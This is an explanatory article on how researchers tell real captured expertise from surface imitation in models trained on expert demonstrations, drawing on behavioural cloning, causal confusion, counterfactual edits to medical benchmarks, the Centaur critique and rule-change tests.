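# Tests that distinguish captured expert competence from surface imitation

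## What is the difference between holding an expert's skill and copying the expert's actions?

Engineers can train a machine-learning model to do skilled work by giving it records of experts doing that work, such as a pilot's control movements, a doctor's diagnoses, or a chess player's games. After enough training, the model makes the same choices as the experts in most ordinary cases. It may have learned what makes those choices right, or it may have learned a pattern that happens to accompany the right choices in the records but might not in other cases. Researchers cannot tell which it has learned by testing it on ordinary cases, so they have devised tests that change the cases.

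In this field, a practitioner is a person who does the skilled work. A demonstration is a record of a situation a practitioner faced and what they did in it.

### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, where a model is trained to predict the practitioner's action from the recorded situation. *Learning to Fly (Behavioural Cloning)*, a University of New South Wales project page, describes a typical case. Pilots fly a set flight plan in a simulator, and each time a pilot moves a control, the software records the movement and the state of the simulation. A learning program then turns these logs into control rules for an autopilot.

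Suppose the log holds N situations, x₁ to x_N, and the practitioner's actions in them, a₁ to a_N. Behavioural cloning then picks

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_i) \neq a_i\}$$

Here π is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and Π is the set of policies the model can represent. The term after the sum is 1 when the policy's action differs from the practitioner's and 0 when it matches, so the formula selects the policy with the lowest average mismatch over the recorded situations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give essentially this rule as the most basic version. They add that developers may replace the 0-or-1 count with a graded penalty such as the logarithmic loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the action the practitioner took. The formula has no term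 for the practitioner's reasons or for the results of an action, so a policy that repeats the practitioner's mistake is counted as correct.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in much the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats their basic training task as a special case of behavioural cloning, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A model trained on court opinions and case notes is to that extent a clone of the lawyers and doctors who wrote them. But unlike a flight log, which comes from a few pilots, the text comes from a great many authors of unequal skill, and a written opinion often leaves out part of what its author saw and heard. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), developers usually follow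 the imitation stage with further training, which moves the model towards the outputs that people prefer when they compare them.

A model trained by imitation can outperform the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes performed better than every player in the data. They attribute this to the model nearly always playing the move it rates most probable, which filters out individual players' scattered errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) points out that this works only if the players' errors are uncorrelated, and describes two other ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates, by drawing on each expert within that expert's speciality or by combining what several experts know. So knowing that a developer trained a model by imitation is not enough to determine what the model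 learned.

### Two hypotheses with the same score

A model has captured an expert's competence if its behaviour depends on the features and relations that make the expert's actions right, so that it stays right when circumstances change. Surface imitation means that the model matches the expert's recorded behaviour through regularities that need not hold outside the records. These rival hypotheses about a model make the same predictions for the recorded cases but different predictions for other cases.

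In an invented example, an operator opens a relief valve whenever the pressure in a vessel is high. The plant logs 1,000 of her decisions, along with the pressure and temperature readings. Pressure and temperature usually rise together, and in 990 of the 1,000 cases either reading alone would lead to the same decision. Two clones imitate her. The pressure clone uses the pressure reading, as she does, but makes a random error in one case out of a hundred. The temperature clone uses only the temperature reading and always applies its rule correctly.

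| Pressure | Temperature | Logged cases | Operator | Pressure clone | Temperature clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 190 | Opens | 99% right | Always right |
| Normal | Normal | 800 | Leaves shut | 99% right | Always right |
| High | Normal | 6 | Opens | 99% right | Always wrong |
| Normal | High | 4 | Leaves shut | 99% right | Always wrong |
| All cases | | 1,000 | | 99% right | 99% right |

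The temperature clone fails whenever temperature and pressure indicate different actions, and in six of those cases it leaves the valve shut when the vessel needs venting. Its 99% is also a blind baseline, the score that a system ignoring the relevant input could reach. Anyone who reports that a clone matches the operator 99% of the time should also report that a system with no access to the pressure gauge scores the same.

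Developers usually test a clone on held-out cases, records from the same logs that they kept out of training. Here that test is close to useless, even with a larger sample. Going from 1,000 held-out cases to 10,000 narrows the margin of error from about 0.6 percentage points either way to about 0.2, but both clones still score 99%. The larger sample does contain about 100 cases in which the signals disagree. The overall score hides these cases, though an engineer who already suspected the temperature gauge could examine them separately. If the signals had never disagreed at this plant, even a longer log would contain no such cases to examine.

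To tell the clones apart, the engineer builds a case with high pressure and normal temperature. The pressure clone will almost certainly open the valve, and the temperature clone will not. A clone that opens the valve every time would also pass this test, so the engineer also needs a case with normal pressure and high temperature.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the same trap in driving. Their illustration is a cloned driver whose camera takes in the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the human driver brakes. The clone learns to brake when the light is on. It does well on the recordings and badly on the road, because the light is an effect of braking and nobody is there to brake first. To test the idea they added a display of the player's previous action to the screens of simple video games, then trained identical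 networks on the same demonstrations with and without it. In the game Pong the networks that could see the previous action had the lower error on held-out demonstrations and earned fewer points when they actually played.

De Haan and colleagues found a similar reversal in results that Wang and colleagues had published on simulated driving. A clone with access to the car's recent path had a better held-out score than one without (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). On the road, it covered about half the distance, with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts vary a lot between runs, and de Haan and colleagues were interpreting someone else's data when they inferred that the clone was copying its own past. The Pong result is cleaner evidence because they planted the misleading signal themselves. In both cases, held-out accuracy ranked the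 clones in the wrong order. *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey of robot learning, still warns that low error on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee success at the task.

Sometimes a model matches the expert's records better by using a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink in the photographs indicated their verdict, and any model that ignored it would have scored worse.

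D'Amour and colleagues study a different problem, in which the records fit both solutions equally well. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out performance. They trained models repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. The models performed equally well on held-out data but differently on stress tests, the team's term for evaluations on specially designed inputs. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A developer who looks only at held-out scores cannot tell such models apart, and may ship whichever one the seed produced.

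### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of behavioural testing can settle whether a system is intelligent. He imagined a machine that converses by teletype, whose programmers have listed the vast but finite set of sensible conversations that two parties could type in an hour. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. Since such a machine could answer every possible question sensibly, a finite list of a model's successes cannot prove how the model produced them.

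Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputed the argument, replying that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Block accepted that an intelligent system could work differently from people. He imagined Martians who behave like humans and are plainly intelligent but have quite different psychological mechanisms. Similarly, a clone can have captured a competence without going through the expert's own steps.

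Tests can still provide evidence that a machine isn't relying on stored answers. Block considered the problem of storage himself, and by his rough figures the table would need 10^1500 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, which is fair for an argument about the concept of intelligence. But testers deal with machines that exist. If a tester picks a case after training has finished, from a range far too large to store, a stored answer is a poor explanation for a pass.

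The likelier rival is a hybrid, which Block mentions in passing, that combines a modest store of answers with some tricks. Reading the temperature gauge is one such trick. A tester who can guess the trick can set a test that defeats it. In Block's chess example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by relaying each one's moves to the other. This would fail against a single opponent, because Jones would have no second player's moves to relay.

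A passed test is evidence only against the shortcuts it would have exposed, as the relief valve example shows. Each clone has a 99% chance of matching the operator on one more logged case, so a match doesn't change the odds between them. When the pressure is high and the temperature is normal, the pressure clone has a 99% chance of opening the valve, and the temperature clone has a 1% chance if we assume it slips one time in a hundred. If the valve opens, the odds in favour of the pressure clone over the temperature clone rise 99-fold. The result doesn't favour the pressure clone over one that responds to a pressure alarm, which would pass the same test but fail if the alarm broke.

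### Competence in part of a domain

A clone rarely fits one of the two hypotheses under all conditions. It might follow the pressure gauge while the plant is starting up, when pressure and temperature often diverge, and follow temperature in steady running, when they hardly ever do. It would then have captured the operator's competence for start-up and be imitating her the rest of the time. A plain yes or no would not describe such a clone, so the tester should give a verdict for a range of conditions, such as that the clone opens the valve correctly at pressures between two stated values, whatever the temperature, on vessels of this type. The tester should also say that the clone's competence outside that range is unknown.

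### When practitioners stop practising

While the operator is still at the gauge, a clone that reads only temperature is a nuisance, since she notices the shut valve and opens it. Telling skill from copying becomes urgent once she has left and the model is the main store of what she knew, because nobody remains to catch the error or say what the right action would be in a new test case. The logs also get worse. If the clone runs the valve for five years, the valve will follow temperature in the new records, and the next clone that reads only temperature will match them perfectly.

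Some employers already anticipate this handover. In April 2026 Meta began recording its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, foresaw agents that "primarily do the work" while staff direct and review. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reported that Meta halted the programme that June after finding that staff across the company could read sensitive employee data.

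Whether people lose a skill when a machine takes over part of it is a separate question, and there is little evidence on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found one study that measured it directly. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland through 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI assistance. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their centres introduced an AI detection aid and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, reviewers who rely on a model may become worse at spotting its mistakes, which is a reason to test the model while the experts are still in practice.

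### The kinds of test

A counterfactual perturbation changes one fact of a case, as with the relief valve, to see whether the answer changes as it should. A rule change alters the task's rules or goal, and the tester tells the model about the change if the model can take instructions. Out-of-distribution tests put the model in conditions that differ from its training data in a stated way, where its early mistakes can lead to situations even less like that data. A rare-event test inserts something that rarely or never appears in the demonstrations, such as an engine failure. Consistency tests compare a model's answers across many cases to see whether they fit a single world model, a representation of the domain's state and how it changes. Researchers also look for such a representation inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the network's internal activity.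 Finally, researchers can give experts and the model the same cases and compare which pieces of evidence affect each one's answers, and by how much.

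## Does the model react to the facts that should change the answer?

A counterfactual perturbation starts from a case that the model already gets right. Suppose a model trained on doctors' notes reads about a patient with a bacterial throat infection and prescribes penicillin, as the doctors did. The tester picks a fact that should matter, such as a penicillin allergy. Before running the model on the altered case, the tester asks a doctor what it would require, and the doctor says the patient needs a different antibiotic. The tester then adds the allergy to the notes, changes nothing else, and compares the model's prescriptions for the two versions.

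The doctor has to answer before seeing the model's prescription, because almost any prescription can look reasonable afterward. Changing only the allergy can be hard, because the new fact may conflict with the rest of the notes. If they say that the patient took amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, last year without trouble, they contradict the added allergy. The model might then still prescribe penicillin because the notes cast doubt on the allergy, and a doctor might do the same. Many language models pick their words partly at random, so the tester should run the unaltered case several times to learn how often the answer changes by chance.

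Adding the allergy is a decisive edit, one that should change the answer. The tester also needs neutral edits, such as a different home town, that should leave the prescription the same. Both kinds are necessary because a model that switches drugs after any change to the notes would pass a test with only decisive edits, and a model that prescribes penicillin to everyone would pass one with only neutral edits.

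Suppose a model ignores the content of an edit and changes its answer in a fraction q of cases regardless. It passes 1 − q of the neutral edits and at most q of the decisive edits, since the new answer must also be correct. Its two pass rates therefore add up to at most 1, whatever q is. A model that reacts to the right facts scores close to 1 on each, for a total near 2. Reporting only one rate isn't enough to tell these models apart, because a model that ignores the content of the edits could still score close to 1 on it.

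### Taking away the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice that the right answer is missing. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Six models answered the original and edited versions of these questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

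| Model | Correct on originals (of 68) | Correct on edited versions (of 68) | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The two models with the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The sample is small, so the order of models with similar drops means little. The published confidence intervals don't help much because they seem to belong to a slightly different set of questions, since their limits are all multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68.

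Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should keep its score, and a fall suggests that it was matching familiar patterns. But the edit changes the list of answers, not the facts about the patient. To get the edited question right, a model must both know the treatment and be willing to reject every specific option. Exams usually ask for the best answer available, and a candidate used to choosing that way might pick the second-best treatment despite knowing the best one.

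A system could also score 100% without reading the cases by always picking "None of the other answers," which is correct in all 68 edited questions. Scores can therefore depend partly on a model's bias toward or against that option, so a high score isn't necessarily evidence of good reasoning, or a low one of pattern matching. To correct for this, the testers could have added questions in which the option replaces a wrong answer and is therefore wrong itself. If these made up half the test, always picking the option would score 50%.

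No doctors took the edited test either. DeepSeek-R1's fall would look ordinary if practising doctors' scores also dropped by 10 points, but even that fall would need explaining if their scores didn't drop at all.

All six models are old, but a newer one has similar trouble. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of substitution in three sets of medical questions and tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2. Every model was worse at rejecting a list of wrong answers than at finding the right answer when it was there. The hardest set came from the JAMA Clinical Challenges, published accounts of difficult real cases, each with four options for what to do next. On this set, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time when it replaced the right option, and GPT-4o did so about 30% of the time. Letting the models write out their reasoning raised the average rate by 2.4 to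 8.5 percentage points, depending on the question set.

Some of these results suggest that models avoid the option itself. Random guessing among four options would select "None of the Above" 25% of the time, but all four Gemma 3 models and three of the four Qwen 2.5 models chose it less often. A lack of medical knowledge alone would leave a model at the guessing rate, so something else must be lowering the rate for these models. The option's wording also matters. When Guo and colleagues replaced "None of the Above" with "I don't know", GPT-5.2's rate of choosing it fell from just over 50% to 25%, and with "I need assistance" it fell to 20%. They treat all three labels as ways of declining to commit to a wrong answer. This is a little unfair, because "I don't know" would be inaccurate for a model that has confidently ruled out every other option.

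Their protocol also makes the substitutions automatically, without a clinician's check like the one that removed 32 of Bedi's 100 questions. When a question asks what to do next and the best step is missing, the second-best step may be defensible, so some of the recorded errors could be answers a good doctor would give.

So exam scores overstate how well these models can recognize that a right answer is missing, which is a weakness in a medical adviser. Neither experiment shows how a model found the right answer to the original question. A better way to test that would be to change a fact about the patient, such as a test result, so that a different option on the same list becomes correct. The format would stay the same, and a bias toward one label could not produce the right answer to both versions.

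### Telling the case in the patient's words

In medicine, neutral edits add or change details that a doctor would disregard. For example, Cai, Wang and colleagues (*Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, 2025) inserted medically irrelevant information into MedQA questions and had clinicians validate the edits. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (*Same Illness, Different Voice*, 2026) changed how the whole case was told while trying to keep its facts the same.

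A language model retold 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient who describes the illness through money and work troubles, and that of a patient whose account is full of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate automatic check looked for every original fact in each retelling and sent back any retelling that failed. Three physicians then reviewed the retellings of 100 cases and found no fact missing or altered.

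Twelve open models, ranging from 3 billion to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), answered all the questions. Average accuracy was 63.5% in the clinician's voice, 54.6% in a patient's voice focused on money and work, and 53.1% in a patient's voice focused on family and tradition. Every model did worse on both patient voices, and the pooled drop was 9.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0). In one case of frontotemporal dementia, the clinical version noted that the patient had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models made the right diagnosis. In the metaphor-rich version, the patient said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for its visual hallucinations.

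The edit was not perfectly neutral. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and about half didn't give the age as a number. Most also added some detail that could matter clinically, such as a home remedy, and new information can be a good reason to change a diagnosis. Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences explain the penalty. The number of added details had no measurable effect on it. The gap was still 6.5 points in the 106 questions where both patient versions gave the age and added at most one relevant detail, though the small sample makes the interval wide (2.6 to 10.5). The gap was 6.8 points in 84 retellings where the generating model had pasted the entire original case after the patient's story, so no original fact could be missing.

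The researchers generated the patient versions with a setting that makes the output more random, so they couldn't separate the effect of the patient's voice from the effect of that setting. They describe the result as sensitivity to these particular retellings, which seems right. The physicians checked the retellings only for facts and realism and didn't try to answer the questions from them, so nobody knows how much accuracy a doctor would lose on a long account full of metaphor.

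Telling the models to ignore how the patient speaks and to reason step by step removed only 22% of the gap. But when each model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case and then answered from its own rewrite, the penalty fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, averaged over the 11 models that could follow the procedure. The models evidently had some of the medical knowledge they needed but failed to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of prose. In a written case, a doctor has already listened to the patient and decided what counts as a symptom, so a model can do well on such cases and still be poor at identifying symptoms in a patient's own account.

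### Removing the instructions from Centaur

The most debated perturbations of an imitation model come from psychology. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) presented a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on written transcripts of about 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. The participants were ordinary volunteers rather than experts, but the training is still behavioural cloning. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models, which psychologists build by hand for one kind of task. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment, the preprint's claim to present the first true unified model of human cognition was stronger than the claim in the published version.

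Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur was using the tasks at all. In one of the experiments, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. A transcript opens with instructions and then describes each tree, the key the person pressed and the points they received. Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and altered the transcripts in three ways:

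- They deleted the instructions and kept the rest.
- They deleted everything except the sequence of key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks, both with the instructions removed and with the false order. It still beat them on two of the four when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. They also report that all three alterations made its predictions significantly worse, so the removed text had been helping it predict.

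The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks because the right response is unclear. Centaur is meant to predict what a person did. The transcript after the order shows someone pressing various keys, plainly not obeying it, so a good predictor would go by that record. Liu and Ding assume that a model with real understanding would print J every time, but a psychologist asked to predict the participant's next key press surely wouldn't answer J every time.

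The result for key presses alone is harder to dismiss. On two tasks, the blind baseline of key presses alone scores higher than the specialised models, so beating those models there is no evidence that Centaur uses the trees, the points or anything else the participant saw.

How far does this extend beyond the tasks they picked? Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the transcripts from a wider range of experiments. They measured how much of a model's predictive success survived:

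$$R = \frac{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

NLL is the negative log-likelihood, the logarithmic penalty that developers use in behavioural cloning. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k options has a penalty of ln k. So R is 1 if the alteration leaves the penalty unchanged and 0 if it raises the penalty to the level of even guessing. With two options, ln k is 0.693, and a model whose penalty rises from 0.45 to 0.49 keeps 0.84 of its success.

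| What remained in the transcript | Average R, eight models and 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The layout of each trial and the choices, with details replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| The choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. This is weak evidence against the model, since the task is fairly easy to work out from a transcript that reports what each tree earned. Blanking out what people saw and what points they got made the predictions fail. Xie and Zhu had found earlier that past choices alone are enough for prediction. Oh and Gobet report that this held on the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27 tasks.

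A model that merely lacked information could hedge and score about 0. The negative scores mean the models were confident and wrong, which suggests that the blanked-out transcripts confused them as well as depriving them of facts. Training a new model on blanked-out transcripts from the start would give a cleaner blind baseline. Oh and Gobet tested their own models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, rather than Centaur.

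They also ran an experiment that happens to pair a neutral edit with a decisive one. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, each trial is independent, so shuffling the earlier trials should not change the next prediction. In a task about choosing between money now and money later, each offer depends on the person's previous answer, so shuffling produces a sequence that could never have occurred. The trained models' predictions barely changed in the odd-one-out task but changed considerably in the money task. The comparison would have exposed a model that always ignored order or always relied on it. It includes only one experiment of each type, but it is better evidence than either would be alone.

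The critics seem to be right that Centaur's main comparison didn't show that it uses the content of every task. But the wider test contradicts the stronger claim that models trained this way only continue a pattern of key presses.

### How many edits does a tester need?

Each of these experiments changes one or two aspects of a case. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) worked out how many edits it takes to establish which inputs a system uses, given an assumption about how the system responds.

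Suppose the relief valve from the plant example could open by degrees, and that a clone sets the opening to

$$\text{opening} = \kappa \, P^{\theta_1} T^{\theta_2}$$

where P is pressure, T is temperature and κ is a constant. The exponents measure how strongly the opening depends on each reading, and an exponent of 0 means that the clone ignores that reading. Suppose the operator's own practice has exponents (1, 0), so that she goes by pressure alone. A temperature clone has (0, 1).

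If the tester raises both readings by 10%, both clones open the valve 10% wider, so the tester can't tell them apart. If the tester raises only the pressure, the temperature clone doesn't react, so it fails. But a clone with exponents (1, 1), which responds to both readings, reacts just as the operator would. To catch that clone, the tester also has to raise the temperature alone.

Khanbayov and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. Let the system have n positive inputs, and let an edit multiply them by a₁ to a_n. Divide the output after the edit by the output before it, and call the ratio r. Then

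$$\log r = \theta_1 \log a_1 + \theta_2 \log a_2 + \dots + \theta_n \log a_n$$

Each edit therefore gives one linear equation in n unknown exponents. Solving for them takes n independent equations, meaning that no edit's row of logarithms is a linear combination of the others'. Making an existing edit bigger, such as multiplying the pressure by 10 instead of 2, doesn't add an independent equation because it only scales both sides of the same one.

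The paper's title is slightly stronger than its theorem. One edit can't show that a system with more than one input uses all of them. It can show whether the system uses a particular input, provided the edit changes only that input and the assumed form holds.

They applied the result to models that take in video and text. They gave each model a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and asked for the droplet's speed. The right answer is the distance the droplet moves in pixels per frame, times the millimetres per pixel, which the ruler supplies, times the frame rate, which the prompt can state. All three exponents should therefore be 1. The three edits were relabelling the ruler, enlarging the whole image (including the ruler), and stating a different frame rate. The table gives the factor by which the reported speed should change when each edit uses a factor of 2.

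| System | Relabel ruler | Enlarge image | State a new frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reports the same speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every column contains ties, so no single edit can sort the four systems, but each row is different from the others.

They also calculated a blind baseline before running any model. They asked each model what scale the ruler showed, and the ruler appeared equally often with its true scale, half of it and double it. A system that doesn't use the ruler has no information about which version it has, and any value it gives is within 10% of the truth for at most one of the three. Its expected score is therefore at most 1/3. In general, the limit is the share of cases in the most common condition, as long as no single answer fits two conditions and nothing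 else in the input reveals the condition. This limit applies to any blinded system, whereas the blind baselines for Centaur are the scores of a particular model run on reduced transcripts.

All three models scored far below 1/3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B each got 0 of 243 right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 1 of 240. They nearly always gave a round number, 0.5 or 1 millimetre per mark, but the true spacing was a sixteenth of an inch, or 1.5875 millimetres. In a control run, the team told the same models to ignore the video and report fixed values, including the ruler's true unedited scale. Each model then scored exactly 1/3, well above its score in the main test.

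The near-zero scores are only weak evidence against the models on their own, because the researchers had made the same mistake. In an earlier version of their protocol, they took the marks to be a millimetre apart, and they caught the error only when their measured speeds differed by 40% from what the physics of free fall predicts. The models' reported speeds are better evidence, because a model that misjudged the marks could still have reported double the speed when the ruler's scale doubled. None did so consistently. Gemini's average reported speed rose by about 60% when the scale was halved and by about 65% when it was doubled, so a tester who had only doubled the scale and looked for a rise might have concluded that it was reading the ruler. Qwen2.5-VL's average fell by about 20% both times, and Qwen3-VL's hardly changed.

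Khanbayov and colleagues then gave the models the scale in words, to test whether their only problem was reading the ruler. The models still didn't convert the distances correctly. The evidence comes from 27 clips of one kind of event, and the team ran all three edits only on Qwen2.5-VL.

### Where the counting rule breaks down

The equation assumes that an edit of a given size has the same proportional effect whatever the starting value. Qwen2.5-VL, the only model tested on the full set of edits, violated this assumption. Halving the ruler's scale implies an exponent of +0.33, and doubling it implies −0.31. No single exponent describes the model, so the theorem can't show which inputs it uses. The limit of 1/3 still applies because it doesn't depend on the equation.

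The original relief valve breaks the assumption too, because it is either open or shut. If the vessel is far below the danger level, raising the pressure by 10% won't change the decision, even for a clone that uses only pressure. For a yes-or-no decision, the edit has to move the case past the point where the expert's answer changes, and the expert has to tell the tester where that point is.

Yes-or-no facts can also combine in ways that a list of separate exponents can't capture. Two readings that are each high or normal give four possible situations. If we take a vessel where both are normal and raise only the pressure in one edit and only the temperature in another, the original and the two edited cases cover three of the four. A clone that opened the valve for high pressure alone but shut it when both readings were high would pass on all three. The ordinary held-out test would catch it,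 because this plant's logs contain plenty of cases with both readings high.

That becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, and changing them one at a time from a single starting case covers only 11, counting the start. Suppose a drug is safe for people with weak kidneys and safe alongside a certain heart medicine, but dangerous when both apply. If neither applies to the starting patient, no single-fact edit will show whether the model's answer accounts for the danger. The tester has to start from a patient to whom one already applies, and only someone who knows the field would think to do so.

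The count also covers only the inputs the tester has listed. No dermatologist would have listed the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs as a relevant fact. A tester could have altered the size, colour and border of a lesion one by one without learning that the classifier relied on the ink. Erasing the ink would have revealed this reliance, but a tester checking only whether the model reacts to the right facts would have had no reason to try that neutral edit.

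## Does the skill survive a change of rules, and would an expert's?

When tax law changes, a tax adviser can read the new statute and work out what it means for her clients. A model trained on her old returns may be able to do the same, or it may have learned only which answers went with which kinds of client under the old law. Changing a single fact about a client tests the model only under the old law, so a rule-change test keeps the clients the same and changes the law instead.

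Suppose the old law lets a business deduct the cost of dinners with its customers, and the tester gives the model an invented statute that forbids this. The tester first asks an easy question, such as whether a shop may deduct a restaurant bill under the new statute. If the model gets this wrong, it hasn't taken in the new rule, and the tester can learn little about its skill at tax from its later mistakes. If it answers correctly, the tester moves on to full returns, where the cost of a dinner may be hidden in a conference fee, and compares the model's score with its score on similar returns under the old law.

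All of these returns should include a dinner, since without one the two laws give the same answer.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, worked out this kind of test for language models. They write the right answer to a case x as

$$y = f_w(x)$$

where w stands for the rules in force. An ordinary held-out test changes x and leaves w alone. Wu and colleagues changed w, on the reasoning that a model with a general grasp of the task should do about as well under one set of rules as under another, provided the two are equally hard.

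They tried this on 11 tasks with four models of the time. The tasks included adding numbers in unusual bases, placing chords on retuned guitars, recalling melodies in other keys, and drawing objects upside down. For each task, they also wrote a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer depends on the new rule. The table gives some of GPT-4's results when they told it to think step by step.

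| Task | Altered rule | Default version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program returns | Lists start at item 1 instead of item 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a group of three in the card game SET | Two cards must share a number and the third must differ | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
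| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Being able to state a rule is evidently a poor guide to being able to use it. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. The check for this task asked which number follows a given one, and GPT-4 was usually right. In the chess task, it gave the new starting squares correctly every time, but it judged openings from those squares barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

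The programming tasks show why the choice of cases matters. Wu and colleagues asked the models to solve HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, in "ThonPy", a made-up version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. The original Python solutions to 111 of the problems also work in ThonPy, so a system that ignored the instruction and wrote perfect Python would pass 67.7% of the set. GPT-4 passed 68.2%, so its overall score can't show whether it followed the instruction. It hadn't simply ignored it, because it passed 40.5% of the other 53 problems, where the new numbering matters. In ordinary Python it passed 82.5% of those 53, so its fall on them was far larger than its overall fall from 87.4% to 68.2%.

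GPT-4 also did better under rules that were probably more common in its training data. When not told to think step by step, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which are both common in computing, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Someone who adds by the general method would have little reason to find base 8 so much easier than base 9.

Wu and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the slower decline in accuracy in base 10 as sums get longer is a sign of memorisation. When the sums grew from two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. But anyone who makes more errors per digit will lose more accuracy on longer sums. If GPT-4 has a 39% chance of getting two digits right in base 9, and errors on different digits are independent, its chance of getting four right is 0.39 squared, or about 15%.

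Worked examples greatly narrowed the gap. One solved sum raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 raised its accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. But a single example can hardly have taught the model to add, so in base 8 it must already have had most of what it needed and failed to use it.

Some of the drops may also have occurred because the altered tasks were harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician who recalls a tune in its usual key and then transposes it has two steps instead of one. The altered versions may also have been too easy if they appeared often in the training data, and nobody knows whether they did. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models combine some general ability with procedures tied to the usual rules, which seems fair for most of the tasks.

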